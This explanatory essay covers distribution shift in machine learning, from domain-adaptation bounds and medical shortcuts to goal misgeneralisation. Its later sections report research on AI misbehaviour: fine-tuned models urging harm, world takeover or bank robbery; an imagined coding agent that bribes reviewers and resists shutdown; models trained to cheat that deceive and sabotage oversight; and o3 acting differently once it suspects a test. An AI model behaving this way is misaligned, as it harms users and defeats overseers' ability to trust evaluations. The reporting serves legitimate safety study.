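Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, which means that the correct label for each input has not changed. Unlabelled deployment data cannot confirm this, because it contains only inputs and would look the same even if every correct label had reversed.

Deployment labels are therefore necessary to test the assumption, but they may not be enough. When the range of possible inputs is vast, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples, just as two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that any set of labels is then consistent with covariate shift, because no input appears with two different labels. To learn anything from the labels, a developer also has to assume that similar inputs usually have similar labels.

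The same paper shows how much can depend on this assumption. In a simplified version of its example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The model labels every input below a cut-off as 1 and all others as 0, and only the cut-off can be adjusted. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their correct label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. The best cut-off is 0.7, which mislabels only the inputs above 0.9, for an error of 10%.

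Now suppose all the deployment inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Reweighting makes the learner ignore every training case outside that range. The remaining cases all have the label 1, so with enough data the learner moves its cut-off up to about 1. If covariate shift holds, the reweighted model is right almost every time, while the original is wrong every time. But if the correct label in that range has changed to 0, the original model is always right and the reweighted one is almost always wrong. The learner has the same data in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from the data alone whether to reweight.

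### A bound on the deployment error

Without assuming covariate shift, it is still possible to limit the deployment error. The best-known result is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. For any model h from a class H of models that a training procedure could produce,

e*(h) ≤ e0(h) + ½ d(p0, p*) + λ

The first term, e0(h), is the error under p0, which a held-out test can estimate.

The distance term, ½ d(p0, p*), measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to the class H. Any two models in H disagree on some share of the inputs from p0 and some share of the inputs from p*. The distance term is the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of models in H. It ignores changes in the inputs that leave the two shares equal for every pair.

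The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error under p0 and error under p* that any single model in H achieves. It is small if one model in H can do well in both settings. If no such model exists, training on p0 alone is unlikely to produce a good model for p*.

To prove the bound, let g be the model that achieves the combined error λ. On a deployment input, h can be wrong only if g is wrong or h disagrees with g. The deployment error of h is therefore at most e*(g) plus the rate at which h and g disagree under p*. By the definition of the distance, this rate exceeds their disagreement rate under p0 by at most ½ d(p0, p*). Under p0, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most e0(h) + e0(g). Adding these terms gives the bound, since e0(g) + e*(g) = λ.

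In the example of region R, the first term is 1.0%. If two models in H disagree exactly on R, the distance term is 10% − 0.01%, or about 10 points. If another model in H is wrong only 1% of the time in both testing and deployment, λ is at most 2%. The bound then limits the deployment error to 13%, fairly close to the actual 10.9%. But a developer would not know enough about λ to do this calculation.

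A developer can estimate the distance without task labels by mixing inputs from p0 and p* and training a classifier to tell which distribution each came from. The estimate ranges from zero, if the classifier does no better than guessing, to its maximum, if the classifier separates them perfectly. No comparable method exists for λ, which depends on the correct answers in deployment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled deployment data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

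The researchers tested the theory on models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained the models on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods, combined with varying amounts of clothing data, and tested them on clothing reviews. They ignored λ, plausibly assuming that words of praise and complaint are much the same for all products. Training on more distant product types led to higher error on clothing, so the distance was useful for comparing sources of training data.

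The numbers were too large to be useful limits on the error, and a model can do quite well even where the bound guarantees nothing. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so the theorem would have allowed an error rate worse than guessing. Working with samples also adds a term for sampling error, which the researchers left out of their approximation. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain and 1,600 word features, this term is nearly 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

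### Why the unknown term remains

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that, without labelled deployment data, no algorithm can in general avoid the distance term or λ, even when covariate shift holds. Neither a small distance nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success.

One example uses closely spaced points along a line. The training distribution contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the deployment distribution contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Any cut-off on the line puts nearly the same share of each set on either side, so for a model that can only choose a cut-off, the distance between the two input distributions is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no point has changed its label. Yet a cut-off that is right for all the training points is wrong for nearly all the deployment points.

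The general proof uses two possible worlds. Both have the same training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs, but the correct deployment labels in one are the reverse of those in the other. Whatever model the learner produces, its deployment error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. Every learner therefore has at least an even chance of being wrong half the time or more in at least one of the worlds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same argument for a region where the training data provide no information about the labels. Making the training and deployment inputs look alike cannot show which labels are correct.

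Few real tasks are this unfavorable. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals as well as machines. The theorem implies only that a guarantee requires some knowledge of how the two settings are related. For example, a doctor may know that a disease produces the same changes in the lungs at any hospital.

A small measured distance can also be falsely reassuring outside such artificial examples. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) discusses label shift, in which each class looks the same in both settings but the class proportions differ greatly. Under label shift, a classifier may fail to generalise even though the distance in the 2010 bound is small.

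### Recent theory

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved on these results mainly by letting the learner abstain, tightening the bound, and assuming a limit on the shift.

A learner that can reject a deployment does not have to guarantee accuracy in every possible one. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data, then either outputs a model with an accuracy guarantee or rejects the deployment data. It must accept if the deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it cannot avoid errors by always refusing. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) presents algorithms of this kind for neural networks, which need no assumptions about the deployment distribution. A drawback of this approach is that the learner may reject an entire deployment because some of its inputs are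 unfamiliar. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts it with PQ learning, in which the model can decline to answer on individual inputs.

The guarantee that comes with acceptance can be weak even when there is no shift. In the standard version, the deployment error is at most λ plus the lowest error that any model in the class achieves under p0, plus a small margin. If there is no shift and the best model in the class is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 10% because it counts that 5% twice, and the guarantee allows an error of 15% plus the margin.

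Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra 5% by changing the learner's aim. The learner now looks for a model h that disagrees with each model f in the class on deployment inputs no more often than f is wrong on training data, apart from a small margin. This includes the model g that achieves λ, so h disagrees with g in deployment at most e0(g) of the time, plus the margin. Since g itself is wrong e*(g) of the time in deployment, the error of h is at most λ plus the margin. In the example without shift, the limit falls from 15% to 10%. A learner can pursue this aim directly because it involves no deployment labels.

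This is a real improvement, but λ remains. Stavropoulos notes that it generally cannot be estimated without deployment labels and that no method can avoid it in the worst case. Computation is another obstacle. The paper considers classifiers that divide d-dimensional space with a flat boundary and are trained on inputs that follow a bell-shaped distribution. For a broad family of algorithms, the work needed to meet the new standard grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the margin, so halving the margin can multiply the work many times.

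Other researchers assume that the shift stays below some fixed size. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the model's loss, a graded measure of error, can rise by at most L for each unit of distance, then a shift of size ρ can raise the average loss by at most L × ρ. This limit can be calculated in full, which is an advantage over a bound with an unknown term. But somebody has to choose ρ or estimate it from samples, and the guarantee no longer holds if the actual shift is larger than ρ.

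It is also unclear how well this theory fits current AI systems. Many are pre-trained on a very large general dataset before they learn a particular task, whereas the classical bounds compare two distributions for the same task. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for analysing the error of pre-trained models and that researchers need new tools.

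### Shift without failure

A model can still do well when the distance between p0 and p* is large, because the bounds only limit how high its error can go. For example, another region, G, might also grow from 0.01% of inputs in testing to 10% in deployment. The weight is again 1,000, and the inputs change by the same amount as they did with R. But if the model is wrong only 1% of the time in G, its overall error stays at 1.0%, and if it is never wrong there, its overall error falls to 0.9%.

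A model's error rate under any distribution is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so if the correct labels stay the same, the error rate rises only when those inputs become more likely overall. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, use this fact to explain why harmful shift is hard to detect. A monitor with access only to inputs may detect that they have changed, but it has no information about which ones the model gets wrong.

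Their experiments used pre-trained models that predict the missing labels in a table from its labelled rows. The researchers tested shifts in 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, a threshold they derived from Hoeffding's inequality. Seven of the shifts were harmful, including one that reduced accuracy by 83.5 points. The other seven were benign by this standard, and one of them, in a dataset on adults' incomes, increased accuracy by 9.4 points. Yet a standard statistical test for differences between two sets of inputs raised an alarm in almost every run on five of the seven benign shifts.

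The researchers chose the datasets for a benchmark, so the even split does not mean that half of all real shifts are harmless. The threshold is also generous, since one of the "benign" shifts reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. Still, the results confirm that the size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to the harm it does.

A simulation in the same paper shows why it matters which features change. It places two classes of points on either side of a straight boundary and compares two changes matched in size. Moving all the points parallel to the boundary changes their distribution but is harmless, because each point stays on the same side at the same distance. Rotating the true boundary puts some points on the wrong side of the boundary the model learned, so accuracy falls.

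In real tasks, it is much harder to know which changes are harmless, because a model may rely on features its developer never intended it to use. Vandenburgh describes a model for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays that relied partly on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. A change in how patients were positioned could therefore change this model's diagnosis, even though it might have been harmless for a model that used only signs of disease in the lungs.

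## Rules and goals that fit the training data and fail outside it

The Covid-19 model that relied on the space above patients' shoulders did well on its test because that space helped to predict the diagnosis in the available data. Vandenburgh explains that the X-rays without Covid came from one public dataset and those with Covid from another. Any consistent difference between the datasets could therefore help the model, just as a sign of disease would. Training favours rules that fit p0, and there are usually many such rules.

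A small example shows why data from p0 cannot always choose between them. Suppose each training case has two features, x1 and x2, which always happen to be equal, and the correct output is x1. Then every rule of the form

f(x) = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2

is right on every training and test case, whatever the value of a. If a deployment case has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the correct output is 1 but the rule's output is a, which could be anything. More data from p0 would not help to fix a. Its value depends on such things as the weights the model started with and the kinds of rule it learns most easily. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases.

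### A pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals

A shortcut is a learned rule that predicts well under p0 because of a coincidence that need not hold under p*. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is an early and careful study of one. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

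They trained a neural network on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH and measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
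| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score at either training hospital because knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images from these two sources, and NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

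The network could have used such a rule. A second network, trained to identify the source of each image, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image made this easy, but the second network did not need them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% confidence.

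To test whether pneumonia detectors used this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
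| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on its own test set and worse on the Indiana images. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in performance between hospitals, which could have many causes. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

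The original network's high score would have misled doctors even at the hospitals that supplied its training data. With its threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the combined test. In separate tests, it cleared 45% of such patients at Mount Sinai and only 23% at NIH, the same share as in Indiana.

Training on data from both hospitals did not clearly make the network worse elsewhere. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was higher than those of networks trained only on Mount Sinai data (0.756) or only on NIH data (0.725), though the margins of error overlap. Both single-hospital networks did about as well in Indiana as on test data from their own hospital. Differences in labelling may also explain part of the results, because Mount Sinai images were labelled positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a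 possibility.

Using a model at only one hospital would not necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell the inpatient wards from the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a pneumonia detector could have learned to recognise the scanner.

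Testing a model at another hospital would not reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so a model trained to diagnose the condition could learn to look for the tube instead. It might then do well wherever doctors use chest tubes, yet miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need the diagnosis most.

Vandenburgh compares this kind of success to reading a stopped clock when it happens to be right. A model's reasons matter even when it is accurate, because accuracy in one place depends on circumstances that can change, and someone who doesn't know which circumstances matter cannot tell when to stop trusting the model.

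More recent medical models have also performed worse on new datasets. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a Covid-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on its original test data and 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution. The drop shows that performance can fall without a change of hospital. It does not show that the model relied on a shortcut, because the second group also included patients from eleven later months of the pandemic.

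### Same training, different models

In the pneumonia study, knowing the hospital improved predictions under p0, so a model that ignored it would have scored lower on the combined test. In other cases, a model with a sound rule and a model with a poor one would score equally well, so training may return either. This is called underspecification.

The standard demonstration is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly from Google. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a common image classifier, on the same labelled photographs from ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. These copies shared their early training on a much bigger image collection but had different random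 starts in the final stage.

The researchers compared the copies on the ordinary test and on stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
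| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in varied settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. Ordinary test scores did little to predict which copies would perform best on corrupted images, so picking the copy with the highest test score would not have been a good way to choose a robust one.

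The average loss of accuracy matters more than the differences between copies, though. Every copy of ResNet-50 did much worse on pixelated images, and even an unusually lucky seed would have reduced the 56-point loss by only a few points. Underspecification explains why identically trained copies fail to different degrees, but not most of the loss here, which all the copies shared. The larger model lost far less accuracy on every stress test except changed brightness, where it did only slightly better. Its copies still differed more under most of the changes than on the ordinary test.

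D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models intended for clinics. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two copies whose stated probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras differed markedly on the fifth, so a hospital choosing between them would have had no reason to prefer one until it switched to the new camera.

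The evidence from a model for skin conditions was weaker. The accuracy of ten copies of the model varied more on certain skin types than overall, which could mean that one copy works less well than another for some groups of patients. The small number of images could explain the variation for most skin types, but probably not for one type that made up about a fifth of the test images. The researchers called this analysis exploratory.

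They also studied BERT, a language model that was widely used at the time. Copies that did about equally well on a language task differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. How much a copy relied on this stereotype-based shortcut therefore depended on its random seed, not only on the model's design and data.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Under distribution shift, the agent may lose the ability to do anything sensible, or it may keep its skills but use them for something other than the intended goal. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

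Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this failure in CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

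The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something close to "go right".

The agent might instead have learned to look for the wall. To check, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But a second part of the system, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and its estimates were about the same with or without a coin. So the two parts had learned different wrong rules, even though the reward used in training was correct.

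Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The original 100,000 levels varied enough in layout to teach the agent to get around, but the coin was always at the end, so the agent could not learn which of the two was the goal. Adding variety works if the designer knows which feature to vary. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which an agent learned the correct goal by continuing to train, without reward, on levels where the coin had been moved.

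Another of their experiments shows that the training data may not specify the right goal. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

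Calling something a "goal" here describes only the agent's behaviour. It does not imply that the agent has desires or stores a description of its goal. Langosco and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over the possible rewards.
- p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is following a mechanical rule, averaged over the possible rules.

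Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour τ is more probable under a model of goal-directed agents, p_agt(τ), than under a model of devices without goals, p_dev(τ). In a test on a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 6.7% for a path that wandered at random because the starting point had moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge whether behaviour looks goal-directed.

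Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking. The cleaning robot that covers its camera earns a high reward because the designer chose the wrong reward function. The CoinRun agent earned a low reward even though its reward function was correct. Checking the reward function for mistakes would have revealed the robot's problem but not the agent's.

### When competence makes a failure worse

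*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a breakdown with a wrong goal, using an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. In training, a computer-controlled partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Its total was clearly negative, far worse than that of an agent moving at random. But when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Standing still or moving at random usually earned a total of about 0 or 1.

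The same reasoning applies outside games. Random errors tend not to push toward the same outcome, and many bad outcomes require a long series of correct steps that a broken system would not complete. A capable system with the wrong goal can complete those steps and get around obstacles. Langosco and colleagues argue that such a system can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, and that a very advanced one might stop its operators from shutting it down.

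In 2022, Shah and colleagues imagined a programming system trained on whether people accept its code. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts a change. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. Once the system is capable enough, it breaks into other computers and steals money to bribe people to click. The researchers called the story "quite implausible" as written, but they knew of no technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

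However, where a single error is dangerous, a system that breaks down can be just as deadly as one that competently pursues a wrong goal. In the Tempe crash, a car travelling at 44 mph killed a pedestrian after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian and predict her path. A wrong goal is worse mainly where serious harm would take skill or persistence.

These experiments also do not show how often the problem occurs. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, though not the spheres example, which used an agent from an earlier project. They point out that countless features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that nobody knows what share of them would lead a system to pursue the wrong goal if they changed.

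### Language models trained on insecure code

A language model can also pick up an unintended rule from a few examples in its instructions. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten sample conversations about sums with two unknown numbers, in which the computer asked for the missing values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The rule "always ask something first" fitted all ten examples. This mistake only wastes time, but later experiments found much more worrying changes.

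Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code and sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming with malicious statements, such as a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

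The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a share of 20% on eight questions the original team had selected after seeing results, but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better estimate of how the model behaves across questions.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on programming alone did not cause the effect. The original team also trained a model on nearly identical insecure code, but changed the apparent intention behind it by having the requests present it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared.

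This resembles CoinRun in that several rules fit the training data. A model could learn "write insecure code when someone asks for code" or something closer to "behave maliciously", and testing it with questions on other subjects can show which it learned. But the CoinRun agent received a correct reward, while Betley and colleagues deliberately trained their model to write insecure code. They were surprised only that the bad behavior spread to other subjects.

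### Explanations of the wider change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All the wrong-advice datasets produced broad misalignment, while the matching datasets of good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers.

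Their explanation is that a language model may learn to represent many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because such a character would give those answers, and the model then shows the character's other behaviour too.

The researchers looked for this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They found a pattern that was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the pattern directly and the behaviour changed as a result.

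Later experiments on other models support this account. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small set of such patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. They could use the model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers, which also suggests that the change builds on something already present.

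A rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning weakens the safe behaviour a model learned earlier. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes this view, and Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for it, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation.

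### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it far less reliable in other models. They fine-tuned 12 models with publicly available weights on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds for each, and counted an effect only if the insecure version was significantly worse. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three others showed it with only one. The seed alone can therefore determine whether a large language model fails this test, just as it affected the image classifiers of 2020.

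The two consistent cases were also the only fine-tuned chat models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger models were generally more susceptible. There is probably no firm size threshold, though. Schreiber and Goldstein cite other work in which a model with 32 billion parameters showed no effect from training on insecure code but about 42% misalignment from training on medical data. Wang and colleagues cite misalignment rates of 40% in models with only 14 billion parameters.

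*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found no consistent trend in susceptibility by release date, although the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be weak evidence about its safety, because the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on that model in general.

Misalignment usually appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs, after the model had learned most of the narrow task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. They conclude that this misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Zhang and colleagues, however, tried several learning schedules and found none that clearly improved broad alignment while fitting the training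 data equally well.

Claims about how easily the damage can be repaired also need care. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found what seemed to be a similarly quick recovery, but this depended largely on differences in response length in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They do not dispute the effect, but they think earlier demonstrations may have overstated its robustness.

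### Whether such failures are accidents

The CoinRun agent fits the definition of an accident well, except that it harmed nobody. Its designers wanted it to collect coins and rewarded it only for that. Emergent misalignment is harder to classify because the experimenters chose the bad data themselves and measured answers to test questions rather than harm.

Outside the laboratory, whether the harm was an accident would depend on how the bad data got there. Wang and colleagues describe three possible routes. A company might fail to notice wrong answers in its training data, and any resulting harm would be an accident. Someone might plant the bad data to corrupt the model, and the harm would be intentional. Or the developer might be unable to judge a very capable system's answers and reward wrong ones by mistake, which would also be an accident.

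Experiments give some evidence of how likely the accidental routes are. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took three quarters. A careful company would probably notice errors on that scale. Ordinary human writing also seems less dangerous than the artificial datasets used in most of these experiments. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. The effect is therefore more of a concern for developers who train on text written by other models.

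Rewarding wrong answers by mistake may be the more realistic danger. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though it showed no misalignment on their main test.

Some cases would be partly intended. A person who fine-tunes a model to write insecure code for a cyberattack intends that harm, but perhaps not the model's later advice to a stranger to rob a bank. The cyberattack would be misuse and the advice an accident, even though one decision caused both. The person would still be to blame for the advice, and since 2025 a developer who knowingly trains a model on bad answers can hardly call such wider effects unforeseeable.

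## AI agents that leave the conditions they were tested in

An AI agent's actions affect its later inputs, so it can cause its own distribution shift even if nothing else around it changes. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file has to work without that file from then on, whereas an image classifier that mislabels an X-ray still receives the same next X-ray.

### How small errors add up

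Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert. A developer records what the expert does in each situation and fits a model to those records. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how badly small copying errors can hurt performance over a long task.

Let e be the share of steps on which the model would act differently from the expert in situations the expert encounters. A task has T steps, and each error adds at most 1 to the total loss. If the model only faced the expert's situations, its errors would add at most e × T on average. After an error, however, it may face a situation that the training records don't cover because the expert avoided it. Suppose a car has learned from a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. Once a slight steering error takes the car to the edge of the road, it has no example of how to steer back, and its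 next error may take it further out.

The chance that the model leaves the expert's path at some point is at most e × T, because it has T opportunities to do so. In the worst case, it leaves at the first step and makes an error at every step, for a total of T errors. The expected number of errors is therefore at most eT × T, or eT². For e = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. If the first error is equally likely to come at any step, the worst case is about 4.9, because the first error, if there is one, comes about halfway through on average. That is still nearly 50 times as high as 0.1.

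The squared term depends on the assumption that the agent never recovers. If it always gets back on course within k steps, each departure adds at most k to the total, and the limit falls to roughly ekT. With k = 5, this is 0.5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed teaching recovery by letting the model act, having an expert show what to do in the situations it gets into, and adding these answers to the training data. Agents based on language models can often correct themselves too, for instance by reading an error message and trying a different command. But an agent can only correct mistakes it notices, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

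Even a system that only makes predictions can change its own inputs if people act on them. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The deployment distribution p* then depends on which model the bank deploys, so the bank has no fixed p* to test a model against. Retraining may help. Suppose the default rate is 5% plus half the rate that the bank's model forecasts. A model trained before the bank used forecasts predicts 5%, and the actual rate becomes 7.5%. A retrained model predicts 7.5%, the rate rises to 8.75%, and with further retraining the process settles at 10%. If each extra point of forecast raised the default rate by more than a point, the forecasts would keep climbing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves that retraining settles if the distribution is not too sensitive to changes in the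 model and the loss function meets certain conditions. The result can still be bad. In this example, the final forecast is accurate, but the default rate has doubled.

### Tests without real consequences

Developers can test an image classifier on photographs of fog before releasing it, but they cannot safely test whether an agent would black out a city by giving it control of a real power grid. Tests of dangerous behaviour therefore rely on simulations, where the agent's actions have no real consequences. This is the most important difference from deployment, and adding more simulated cases does not remove it. Connecting the test to real systems would make it more realistic, but a failure could then harm people outside the test.

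Some models can tell tests from real use, so their behaviour in a simulation may not be a good guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models and people recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in chats. Because the models were asked, the experiment does not show how often they consider the question unprompted.

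Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The rate of these actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

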